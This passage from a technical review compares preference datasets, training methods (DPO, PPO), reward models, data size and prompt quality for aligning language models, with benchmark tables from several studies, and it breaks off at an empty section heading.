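The datasets rank in the same order in both columns and in the full-size runs, so UltraFeedback's lead does not come from having more pairs. Under either method, moving from the worst of the five datasets to the best adds 6.3 points, while moving from DPO to PPO adds 0.7 on average. The researchers therefore ranked the data first among the choices they studied, ahead of the training method, the reward model and the prompts for PPO.

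Size still had some effect for StackExchange. Under DPO, cutting the dataset from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered the trained model's overall score by 1.1 points, to just below the SFT model's. Its truthfulness score fell from 67.4 to 56.2, erasing the entire gain, although its coding and instruction-following scores rose.

The datasets' ranking by average score changes less between DPO and PPO than their scores in individual categories do. Nectar was almost level with UltraFeedback on truthfulness under DPO (68.1 against 69.3) but far behind under PPO (60.1 against 71.5). On reasoning, it had the lowest score of the five datasets under DPO (45.8) and the second highest under PPO (51.2). These changes largely cancel out in the average.

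### Five datasets on eight newer models

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared fewer datasets on more models. The team, from the Technical University of Munich and IBM, used DPO throughout and kept each model's settings fixed across datasets. Three of its five datasets were the Tülu 3 preference mixture, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, which the paper calls simply HelpSteer. The other two were:

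- ORPO-DPO-mix-40k, a selection of 44,218 high-scoring pairs from other open datasets (ORPO is another training method, which the team did not use)
- Code-Preference-Pairs, with about 55,000 pairs, each matching a working program with a copy into which the makers had inserted bugs

The eight starting models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Six already had public versions trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Meta and Alibaba had not released SFT versions of the other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the team fine-tuned those itself on the SFT examples from Tülu 3.

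The averages here measure something different from those of Ivison and colleagues. They weight 14 benchmarks equally, so TruthfulQA counts for a fourteenth of the average instead of a sixth. None of the benchmarks tests safety or uses GPT-4 as a judge.

The Tülu 3 mixture raised the average most for both models, followed by the ORPO mix and then UltraFeedback. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 50.09 to 53.96 with the Tülu 3 mixture, 52.09 with the ORPO mix, 51.39 with UltraFeedback, 50.44 with HelpSteer2 and 50.16 with the code pairs. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 56.55 to 59.56 with the Tülu 3 mixture, 58.52 with the ORPO mix, 58.39 with UltraFeedback, 58.11 with the code pairs and 57.02 with HelpSteer2. The ORPO mix and UltraFeedback were nearly level on Qwen, and the order of HelpSteer2 and the code pairs differed between the two models.

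| Starting model | Before DPO | Tülu 3 mixture | HelpSteer2 | Code-Preference-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.09 | 53.96 | 50.44 | 50.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.55 | 59.56 | 57.02 | 58.11 |
| Apertus 8B | 44.90 | 47.66 | 45.38 | 45.06 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.04 | 48.27 | 45.78 | 46.51 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.61 | 50.87 | 46.51 | 45.92 |
| Instella 3B | 43.53 | 45.59 | 43.94 | 43.72 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 34.04 | 35.31 | 33.66 | 32.63 |
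| OLMo 2 1B | 33.29 | 37.63 | 34.99 | 35.30 |

The Tülu 3 mixture beat the other four datasets on all eight models, with gains of 1.3 to 4.3 points. The order of the other four depends on the model. For example, HelpSteer2 did better than the code pairs on five models and worse on three.

Training lowered the average in five of the 40 runs, all on the two SmolLM models. HelpSteer2 and the code pairs each lowered it on both. The fifth case is SmolLM3 with either UltraFeedback or the ORPO mix. One of these datasets lowered the average to 45.69 and the other raised it to 49.55, but the paper's summary table and its detailed tables list the two scores under opposite datasets. The same mismatch appears for all six additional models, so only the Llama and Qwen results can safely be used to compare UltraFeedback with the ORPO mix.

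Scores on individual benchmarks changed much more than the averages. The Tülu 3 mixture raised Llama's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 12.08 to 22.66. It also raised Llama's score on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as a minimum length, from 72.45 to 80.35. UltraFeedback did not improve Llama's IFEval score (71.59) but raised Qwen's from 68.06 to 75.74.

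The code pairs had the most lopsided effect. They raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, by almost 13 points and cut its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by almost 10. Llama's average changed by less than a tenth of a point despite these large shifts. Qwen's programming score rose by nearly as much, and its science score didn't fall.

The code pairs also raised Llama's TruthfulQA score from 46.84 to 56.15, about as much as the Tülu 3 mixture did. Pairs of working and broken programs are very unlikely to have taught Llama about popular misconceptions, so at least some gains on TruthfulQA probably reflect something other than truthfulness. This is a reason to be cautious about the benchmark, which accounted for half of UltraFeedback's lead in the 2024 comparison.

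### Reward models trained on different datasets

The gaps between datasets are even wider for reward models, at least on one part of *RewardBench*. Its Chat section tests whether a reward model can tell a good response from a bad one, while Chat-Hard tests whether it can tell a great response from a good one.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA paper, brings together Chat-Hard results from two 2024 papers. Shen and colleagues found that a reward model built on Llama 2 7B Chat scored below 55%, close to guessing, after training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. The other paper, also from NVIDIA, used the far larger Llama 3 70B. That model scored no higher than 60% after training on HH-RLHF, the original HelpSteer or Open Assistant (a dataset written and ranked by volunteers), but above 80% after training on HelpSteer2.

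Wang and colleagues collected new preference labels for HelpSteer2, which gave them only 6,766 training pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 80.3%, a striking result for such a small dataset. But it was built from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a strong model that scores 70.2% as a judge even without this training.

The effect of a dataset also depends on the size of the reward model. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The one with 13 billion parameters scored 49.3% on Chat-Hard, and the one with 70 billion scored 60.5%. Adding five more datasets raised the smaller model's score to 61.2% but lowered the larger model's to 52.2%.

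Wang and colleagues attribute the older datasets' low scores to noisy labels. They may be right, but a low Chat-Hard score doesn't make a dataset useless. The reward model that scored 49.3% was used to train the model with the PPO average of 62.2, the best result of any dataset in that comparison. Telling good responses from bad ones may be enough to improve a 13-billion-parameter model whose own responses vary a lot in quality. A stronger model would presumably need a reward model that can make finer distinctions.

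No single dataset is best on every part of *RewardBench* either. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on samples of several sizes from four datasets. At every size, UltraFeedback did best on Chat, HH-RLHF on Reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on Safety, so the amount of data can't explain the pattern.

### Why the cause remains unclear

So the choice of dataset affects scores, sometimes by several points. But these tests compare whole public datasets, so it is much harder to tell which property of the data causes the difference.

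At equal dataset size, models trained with UltraFeedback score 3.2 points higher than models trained with HH-RLHF under DPO, and 4.3 points higher under PPO. The datasets differ in their prompts, response models, judges and response lengths, and any one or more of these differences could explain the gap. The PPO results don't help separate them, because the PPO runs took their prompts and labels from the same datasets.

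Ivison and colleagues' explanation was that machine-made data works best, particularly when the judge scores each aspect of a response separately, as in UltraFeedback. They also pointed to HelpSteer, whose human annotators scored several aspects and which matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the pairs. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, response models and annotators, so the aspect scores may not be the reason HelpSteer did as well.

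The two versions of UltraFeedback are a cleaner comparison because they share prompts, response models and a judge. The version with averaged aspect scores came out 0.7 points ahead. That is barely more than the difference between the two PPO runs with identical setups, and far less than UltraFeedback's lead over most other datasets.

Like UltraFeedback, Nectar has responses written by language models and labels from GPT-4, and the size-matched runs used the same number of pairs from each. Models trained on Nectar still scored 2.6 points lower under DPO and 3.5 points lower under PPO, so GPT-4 labels can't fully explain UltraFeedback's success. The remaining possible explanations are the prompts, the mix of response models and the way GPT-4 gave its judgments.

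Testing more public datasets in the same way would not solve the problem, because their properties vary together. If prompts, response models, judge and size had only two options each, there would be 16 combinations, and the existing datasets cover only a few. Datasets that rely on forum votes have responses written by forum users, while those that use GPT-4 as judge have responses written by language models. To separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the writers, one would need a dataset such as forum answers judged by GPT-4, but none of the fourteen has this combination.

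The comparison by Djuhera and colleagues is also hard to interpret because they did not match the datasets for size. The Tülu 3 mixture, with 272,898 pairs, is about 25 times the size of HelpSteer2. With one pass through the data in batches of 128, Llama received around 2,130 updates from the Tülu 3 mixture and only about 83 from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 may have done poorly only because 83 updates are too few to change a model much. Giving each dataset the same number of updates might not be fair either, because the smaller one would have to repeat its pairs many times. The best time to stop training also varies by benchmark. In a long PPO run on UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues found that IFEval scores peaked after half a pass and grade-school mathematics scores after one, while AlpacaEval 2 scores were still improving in the third.

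The Tülu 3 mixture includes UltraFeedback, so comparing the two partly measures the effect of adding a lot of other data to UltraFeedback. Its makers also designed it for Llama 3.1 models that had already been trained on the Tülu 3 examples. Djuhera and colleagues prepared both Llama and Qwen with those examples and used the Tülu 3 training settings for both. This probably helped the mixture, but it can't be the only reason for its success, because the mixture also gave better results than UltraFeedback on the six models that other developers had prepared.

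The gain from a dataset also depends on the model trained on it. UltraFeedback added 4.2 points to Tülu 2 13B. When Ivison and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the same supervised fine-tuning and then trained it on UltraFeedback with DPO, the gain on the same benchmarks was 2.8 points, and reasoning got worse instead of better. In tests by Djuhera and colleagues, UltraFeedback added 1.3 points to Llama 3.1 8B and 1.8 to Qwen. Some of that drop must come from their different benchmarks, but newer models may also have less to learn from responses that older models wrote in 2023.

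Both groups also ran narrower experiments that come closer to isolating a cause. Ivison and colleagues trained on parts of UltraFeedback with different prompt sources or response models, and Djuhera and colleagues filtered pairs out of all five of their datasets. Size is the easiest property to isolate, because a random sample of a dataset has the same kinds of prompts, the same response models and the same judge as the whole.

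## Does more data give a better model?

More pairs from the same dataset nearly always make a reward model better at predicting the rest of that dataset's labels. They help much less on outside tests, and sometimes lower the model's scores. The clearest gains on those tests came when developers also cleaned the data or added new prompts.

### What each doubling buys

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 TL;DR comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, so an eightfold increase added a little over three points. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

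Meta had far more data for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open chat models. Its team measured accuracy on 1,000 comparisons held out from each batch of human labels, and accuracy was still rising when the team had used all its data. Shen and colleagues put the total at 2.9 million pairs. The team added pairs week by week as it collected them, so the later pairs may also have differed in kind from the earlier ones.

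The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. A steady gain per doubling never levels off, but each doubling takes twice as many new pairs as the last. A model trained on 8,000 pairs needs 8,000 more for the same gain that takes another 1.45 million when starting from 1.45 million. If the TL;DR rate had held from 65,000 pairs to 2.9 million, it would have added about six points.

Even the gain per doubling seems to shrink. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge, which let them look up the "true" score of any response. They trained much smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its labels. The training data grew from 600 comparisons to 300,000, always with 300 per prompt, so it covered between two prompts and 1,000. Each small reward model then picked the best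 of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest average gain in true score closely followed

$$\text{gain} = a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Doubling the data from 600 comparisons raises the square root by 0.13. Doubling it from 150,000 raises it by 0.10 and takes 250 times as many new comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm, which means a constant gain per doubling, fit about as well. The exact rate of the slowdown is therefore uncertain.

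The formula comes from a simple model of the problem. Suppose the scores of responses follow a bell curve. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, and it gives no reason to prefer any response outside that set. The best a language model can do is pick the top one among those that suit the prompt, and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of $\log n$. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain $\Delta$ obeys

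$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, $p$ is the share of responses that suit a given prompt, and $K$ is how far the language model may drift from its starting point, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, increasing $K$ can't raise the limit, and with a small $K$, extra comparisons can't either. A developer who collects more data may therefore have to loosen the penalty on drift to benefit.

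These experiments used no human labels, and no language model was trained on the scores. The same judge labeled the training pairs and scored the results, so the curve shows how fast a reward model learns that judge's preferences. Accuracy on held-out pairs measures much the same thing.

### Four datasets and two measures

Shen and colleagues compared that kind of accuracy with an outside test. They trained reward models on samples of increasing size from each of four datasets: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF, a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 30,000 pairs, and the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes without ties. They built the reward models on OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (1 billion) and two versions of Llama 2 (7 billion).

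Accuracy on held-out pairs rose with sample size, at rates that varied by dataset and model. PKU-SafeRLHF had the highest average gain, at 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling of the sample, depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less per doubling than the smaller ones on every dataset.

The researchers also measured how much of each dataset a reward model needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy. It needed 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF and at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF, so they concluded that PKU-SafeRLHF contains little redundancy. But the number of pairs is similar, since those shares amount to 14,000 to 35,000 of HH-RLHF's 140,000 pairs and at least about 15,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Shen and colleagues reply that the Chatbot Arena set is about as small as PKU-SafeRLHF, yet a reward model needs a smaller share of it.

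The 95% threshold is also easier to reach on a dataset with low final accuracy, because guessing alone gives 50%. A reward model that ends at 60% accuracy reaches the threshold at 57%, after 70% of its total improvement over guessing, while one that ends at 90% reaches it at 85.5%, after 89% of its improvement.

More data did not raise *RewardBench* scores for most datasets in most categories, and sometimes it lowered them. It also did not change which dataset led each category. UltraFeedback led on Chat even with the two smallest reward models, and PKU-SafeRLHF's advantage was larger with those models than with Llama 2.

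In the most striking case, training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave a better model in one category than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues do not name the category, but it is almost certainly Safety, where PKU-SafeRLHF led throughout. Roughly a quarter of HH-RLHF comes from red-teaming, so a typical sample of 140,000 would contain nearly 40,000 pairs about harmful requests, about four times the whole PKU-SafeRLHF sample. The content of those pairs must therefore matter more than their number, and HH-RLHF's come mostly from a weak early model.

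### Why the two measures diverge

If the paired responses in a dataset differ in politeness but never in whether their code works, adding 10,000 more such pairs will help a reward model judge politeness and raise its accuracy on held-out pairs. It won't help the model choose between a working program and a broken one, because the dataset has no labeled comparisons between the two.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes this idea precise with a measure called *connectivity*, which is how well the comparisons in a training set determine the score differences that matter on the test set. Good test results also require large *margins*, or gaps between the scores of the two responses. The researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback, and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs. SHP had the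 highest connectivity, but UltraFeedback gave the best accuracy because its margins were much larger. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test data, but the number of pairs can't explain the differences because the training sets were the same size.

A much larger experiment shows how far the answer depends on the test. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, with users' votes as labels. They then followed the loss on 12 outside test sets, which fell into three groups:

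- On tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as fluent answers that miss the question, models of every size kept improving as the data grew.
- On tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, the result depended on the size of the model. The largest improved steadily and the smallest on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two tests and got worse on harder ones.
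- On tests of subjective preference, no model kept improving. The loss soon stopped falling, or even rose.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the last result. Early in training, the reward model relied heavily on length. It was right on 82% of validation pairs in which the chosen response was longer, but on only 57% of the rest. With more data, it gradually relied less on length, and relying less on length lowers scores on a test whose judges favor long answers. When the largest model picked among 256 responses, its results on AlpacaEval, which favors length, peaked after 0.6 million training pairs. Its results on Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to look for concise answers, improved until about 10 million.

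Style can't be the whole explanation. Adjusting for length and formatting barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, one of the subjective tests, and more data did not help there either.

Training on the forum pairs first still helped. After further training on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.4 on the Reasoning part of *RewardBench*, compared with 88.0 for the same model trained only on HelpSteer2. The benefit was generally smaller when the second dataset was larger.

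### Forty million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest open attempt to scale preference data, found that more data helped only when it was carefully cleaned. The team gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts, the responses or both for over 99% of the pairs.

The team at Skywork AI cleaned the data in two stages. In the first, which covered about a million pairs, annotators checked labels using search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled further pairs after seeing similar examples that people had labeled. Over eight rounds, the team searched for public pairs that resembled the ones its current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining pairs without human help. This left 26 million pairs.

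To separate the effect of size from that of cleaning, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on several versions of the collection as it grew. "Corrected" means they also put back rejected pairs with the labels reversed. The scores are averages over reward model benchmarks.

| Data from the first stage | Uncleaned | Cleaned | Cleaned and corrected | Cleaned without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
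| Starting set, about 80,000 pairs | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| After four rounds | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 |
| After eight rounds | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 |

The researchers credit both size and cleaning without dividing the gain between them, but their numbers allow a rough split. The best version is 13.0 points above the uncleaned starting set. Growing the data without cleaning it added 2.2 points, and cleaning and correcting the starting set without growing it added 3.0. The remaining 7.8 points appeared only when the team did both. Some of that probably came from better cleaning in the later rounds, because the reward models that guided it had improved.

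In the second stage, adding another 12 million uncleaned pairs made the reward model no better than the one trained on the starting set. With cleaned data, the same stage produced the largest improvement of the project. An early 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 cleaned pairs, 1.8% of the version of the dataset then available, outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

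Combining datasets without cleaning them did not give a better model than the best single dataset either. When the team merged nearly all the popular public datasets, the resulting reward model averaged 68.9, compared with 68.8 for UltraFeedback alone and 69.4 for the best single dataset, a mixture made for a small model called OLMo 2. Similarly, in the fourteen-dataset comparison, HelpSteer matched HH-RLHF with a small fraction of the pairs.

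The cleaned data also produced better language models, which higher benchmark scores for reward models do not guarantee. Liu and colleagues started with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with Skywork's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while using the new reward model of the same size raised it to 40.9.

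### More pairs or more prompts?

A developer can enlarge a dataset by making more pairs from its existing prompts or by adding new prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024) tested both methods with DPO. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and pairing them in more ways expanded it from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then to 383,000. On average, the largest version did no better than the smallest, and scores fell slightly on three benchmarks, including one of grade-school mathematics. In the tests that added new prompts to a dataset, scores rose on several benchmarks.

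The extra UltraFeedback pairs added no new text or judgments, because GPT-4 had already scored all four responses and those scores determine the label of every possible pair. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment with a similar result, though its differences are too small to prove much. A model trained to write sonnets improved very slightly with sets of 65 and 97 pairs, and not at all with 325 pairs from 65 prompts.

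But some new prompts are more useful than others. *Tulu 3* added three sets of prompts, each meant to improve one skill. The set for following precise instructions raised the score for that skill and the overall average. The sets for mathematics and coding improved neither skill and slightly lowered the average. In *ALMA* (2024), 50,000 prompts chosen for variety gave better results than the same number chosen at random.

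*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) reports a seemingly opposite result. For the same amount of annotation, adding responses per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. But the study added new responses, whereas the *Tulu 3* team rearranged existing ones. The language model learns to imitate the top-ranked response, which is also likely to be better when there are more to choose from. The study measured success by a reward model's average score, not by benchmarks of separate skills, so it may have missed some of the benefit of a wider range of prompts.

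Developers can also make each pair more useful by recording more than the label. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among annotators as a sign of how strong each preference was. Its reward model matched the final *RewardBench 2* score of a model trained the ordinary way, using about 30% fewer pairs.

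## How much do the range and quality of the prompts matter?

Prompt topics influence which skills a model gains, but they explain only part of the difference between datasets. Variety probably helps, as it did in *ALMA*, though the best-known test can't separate the effects of variety and size. In one 2026 experiment on prompt quality, rewriting weak prompts improved the models, but removing them made the models worse.

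### UltraFeedback, one source at a time

In 2024 Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback into six parts, one for each older dataset that had supplied its prompts. They trained a separate copy of Tülu 2 13B on each part with DPO and ran the same benchmarks as in their fourteen-dataset comparison. The same pool of 17 models wrote the responses in every part, and GPT-4 judged them all, so the parts differ mainly in their prompts and size.

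| Source of the prompts | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | – | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 47.6 | 44.5 | 55.7 | 91.6 | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 49.2 | 44.0 | 60.8 | 92.2 | 45.5 | 57.8 |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 60.2 | 87.5 | 50.3 | 57.9 |
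| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 58.4 | 90.6 | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 50.6 | 47.5 | 59.9 | 89.9 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| FLAN | 20,939 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 91.3 | 48.9 | 58.9 |
| Full dataset | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The average also includes factual knowledge, which stayed between 55.2 and 55.5 for every model.

Different sources helped with different skills. Of the six sources, FLAN gave the best truthfulness score, UltraChat the best reasoning, ShareGPT the best instruction following and FalseQA the best safety, while Evol-Instruct and UltraChat tied on coding. TruthfulQA came first in no category, although the researchers write that every source came first in at least one. Some of the leads are too small to mean much from a single run. For instance, FalseQA's safety score is only 0.4 points above the SFT model's.

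ShareGPT had a more noticeable effect, raising instruction following by 6.1 points and lowering safety by 4.3. The two Chatbot Arena datasets showed the same pattern more strongly, but GPT-4 judged the ShareGPT responses, so a preference for toxic answers among Arena's visitors can't explain the drop in safety here. The prompts in both ShareGPT and Arena are questions that people put to chatbots, and perhaps training on such prompts makes a model less cautious, whoever judges the responses.

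Training on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts, which are the benchmark's own questions, lowered the truthfulness score by 0.9 points. This is some evidence against the worry that UltraFeedback inflates scores by leaking test questions. The same questions could still raise scores as part of a larger dataset, because 811 pairs alone may be too few to change a model much in either direction.

The full dataset beat its best part, FLAN, by 2.1 points. Ivison and colleagues concluded that a diverse set of prompts is important, but the full dataset is also almost three times the size of FLAN. More than half of its lead comes from truthfulness, the score that fell most when the same researchers cut StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908. The lead may therefore be due as much to size as to variety.

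A random sample of about 20,000 pairs from the full dataset would have helped to settle this. The nearest substitute in the same study is three subsets, each with 10,000 prompts from across UltraFeedback but with responses from only some of the 17 models. These mixed subsets averaged between 57.3 and 58.1. Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, each with about as many pairs but from a single source, averaged 58.1 and 58.6. Variety showed no advantage at that size, although the narrower choice of response models may have lowered the mixed subsets' scores.

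The average scores for the four larger parts of UltraFeedback differ by at most one point, even though their prompts range from standard language-processing tasks to casual conversations with ChatGPT. All four also scored at least as well as 60,908 pairs from HH-RLHF, which averaged 57.8. FalseQA matched that average with only 2,339 pairs. If UltraFeedback's success came from one especially good set of prompts, most of its parts should have scored much lower than the rest. Its responses or labels probably explain much of its lead over HH-RLHF.

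PPO allows a cleaner test of prompts because the language model can train on unlabeled prompts, so researchers can change the prompts and keep the reward model the same. Ivison and colleagues found that training on prompts more like those in the test improved results on a single skill, such as mathematics, but changing the prompts had little or no effect on overall performance.

### What the prompts ask for

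Djuhera and colleagues compared the contents of their five datasets by having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, label every prompt. The model assigned each prompt to one of 12 task types and rated its difficulty and quality. The table gives the five largest types for the four general datasets. The fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, is all coding.

| Type of task | Tülu 3 mixture | ORPO mix | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 |
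|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 37.6% | 49.1% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 8.5% | 13.4% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 3.4% |

The figures for the Tülu 3 mixture are somewhat uncertain. The paper's bar chart and its full breakdown agree on the shares above, and the breakdown adds up to 100%. But another table lists information seeking at 48.6% and mathematics at 5.3%, with no explanation for the difference.

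Information seeking, which covers requests for facts, explanations and summaries, is the largest prompt type in all four datasets. The datasets differ most in mathematics. The ORPO mix has roughly 12,800 mathematics prompts and UltraFeedback about 2,200, although UltraFeedback is the larger dataset. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B both scored higher on a grade-school and a competition mathematics test when trained on the ORPO mix than when trained on UltraFeedback, by 1.6 to 3.5 points. On instruction following, however, Qwen scored 2.7 points higher when trained on UltraFeedback.

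This makes it likely that the mix of tasks matters, but a model doesn't need many mathematics prompts to improve at mathematics. UltraFeedback raised Llama's score on the competition test from 12.08 to 18.81. That is nearly two thirds of the gain from the Tülu 3 mixture, which has perhaps 20 times as many mathematics prompts. *Tulu 3* likewise found that adding a set of mathematics prompts did not improve mathematics scores. Part of the gain may come from general habits, such as writing out the steps of a solution.

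Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of mathematics prompts matters more than their share of the dataset, because the Tülu 3 mixture did better in mathematics than the ORPO mix despite its lower share. However, it did better only on the competition test. The ORPO mix scored higher on the grade-school test for both models.

The datasets differ less on the other labels. Most prompts in all five are of medium or high difficulty. The researchers infer that harder prompts make preference training more effective, but because all five datasets share this trait, it can't explain why some give better results than others. At least 95% of the prompts in each dataset are safe, and nearly all are in English, except in the Tülu 3 mixture, where about 12% are not.

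### Clear and unclear prompts

The quality rating measures how clear, specific and well structured a prompt is. In four of the datasets, more than 75% of prompts were rated good or excellent. In HelpSteer2, 35% were rated average or worse, often because they lacked context or did not make clear what the user wanted. HelpSteer2 also produced some of the smallest gains in the five-dataset benchmark. But it is by far the smallest of the five datasets, and the code pairs, whose prompts were rated highly, produced no larger gains on several models.

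Djuhera and colleagues also scored every response with a separate reward model called FsfairX. In most of the datasets, the average score of the chosen responses rose with the quality of the prompt. They present this as the first empirical evidence that badly written prompts may weaken preference training.

The correlation may not be causal. FsfairX was trained on preference pairs, which don't make scores comparable across prompts, so it might give higher scores to any answer to a long, detailed request. The scores of the rejected responses also rose with prompt quality, and DPO learns from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses, so higher scores for both may not improve training. Scores also rose with difficulty, so it's hard to attribute the increase to clarity alone.

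The code pairs were an exception, since even their worst-rated prompts had chosen responses with high scores. Many of these prompts had contradictory requirements or left out information, but the response models made sensible assumptions and wrote working programs anyway.

Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering the data by prompt quality alone did not improve on the unfiltered Tülu 3 mixture. Llama averaged 53.29 with the filtered data and 53.96 with the Tülu 3 mixture, while Qwen averaged 58.18 and 59.56. This could mean that poor prompts were doing little harm. But filtering also changes the size of a dataset and its mix of tasks, so clearer prompts may have helped too little to make up for those changes. The team used quality ratings as one of several filters for its own combined dataset, UltraMix.

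Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) repaired weak prompts instead of removing them in *Instruction Quality Matters*. They reasoned that a bad prompt limits every response to it. For example, if a prompt asks for a summary of an article but leaves out the article, even a strong model can do little except ask for the text, and a judge has to choose between poor answers.

The researchers drew 32,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback and treated each one as follows:

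1. The model they planned to train wrote two responses.
2. A reward model scored both. If the lower score was below a set threshold, the prompt went on to be rewritten.
3. GPT-4o rated the prompt on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and whether anyone could answer it, and explained each rating.
4. GPT-4o rewrote the prompt to fix these problems, and the process started again, with up to three rewrites in all.

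The reward model then labeled the final pairs, and the researchers trained on them with DPO. They compared the results with those from the original prompts and from other ways of improving the data. The table shows win rates for Llama 3 8B on three benchmarks of open-ended answers. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for length.

| Training data | MT-Bench | Evol-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
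| Original prompts | 39.7 | 33.3 | 11.9 |
| Original prompts, weak ones removed | 34.1 | 28.0 | 9.0 |
| Prompts paraphrased without feedback | 33.8 | 30.3 | 9.8 |
| Weak prompts rewritten with feedback | 47.8 | 35.8 | 18.8 |

Rewriting with feedback gave the best result on all three benchmarks, and removing weak prompts did worse than leaving the data alone. Paraphrasing did worse too, so changing the wording is not enough by itself. Rewriting also raised all three win rates for a second model, Mistral 7B, though its average ratings for single answers fell slightly on two benchmarks.

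This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation, because the researchers changed the prompts and retrained the models. But each rewrite also came with two new responses, and the process stopped once both scored well, so a weak prompt had up to four chances to get a good pair. Some of the gain may come from those extra attempts. The main comparison cannot show how much, because it did not include a version with new responses to the original prompts.

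Rewriting can also turn a prompt into a different task. Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept their original purpose. Lee and colleagues found that rewriting changed a measure of difficulty only slightly, so the rewritten prompts are unlikely to have helped simply by being easier.

The benefit was less consistent when the model went through several rounds of writing new responses and training on them. Lee and colleagues added one rewriting step per round to three such procedures. In one, the win rate on MT-Bench rose from 50.6 to 55.9. In another, the MT-Bench win rate didn't change, and the win rate on Evol-Instruct fell from 47.0 to 44.3.

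A clear prompt can still produce uninformative pairs. *AIR* (2025) tested selecting prompts by how much the scores of different models' responses varied. Prompts whose responses scored about the same gave better results on every benchmark than prompts whose responses scored very differently. Selecting prompts this way also worked better than older methods that used a language model to pick them.

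A pair with one good and one terrible response has the clearest label, but DPO soon learns to separate the two, and the pair then has little effect on training. Lee and colleagues give this reason for wanting prompts that raise the quality of the worst response as well as the best. A pair of responses close in quality affects training for longer, if its label is right.

The *AIR* experiments also tested whether including earlier turns of a conversation in the prompt helps. The only gain was a marginal one on the second turn of MT-Bench. Multi-turn prompts are one of the more obvious features that HH-RLHF has and UltraFeedback lacks, but this evidence suggests they do little to improve scores on standard benchmarks.

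### Why training on one dataset may not carry over to another

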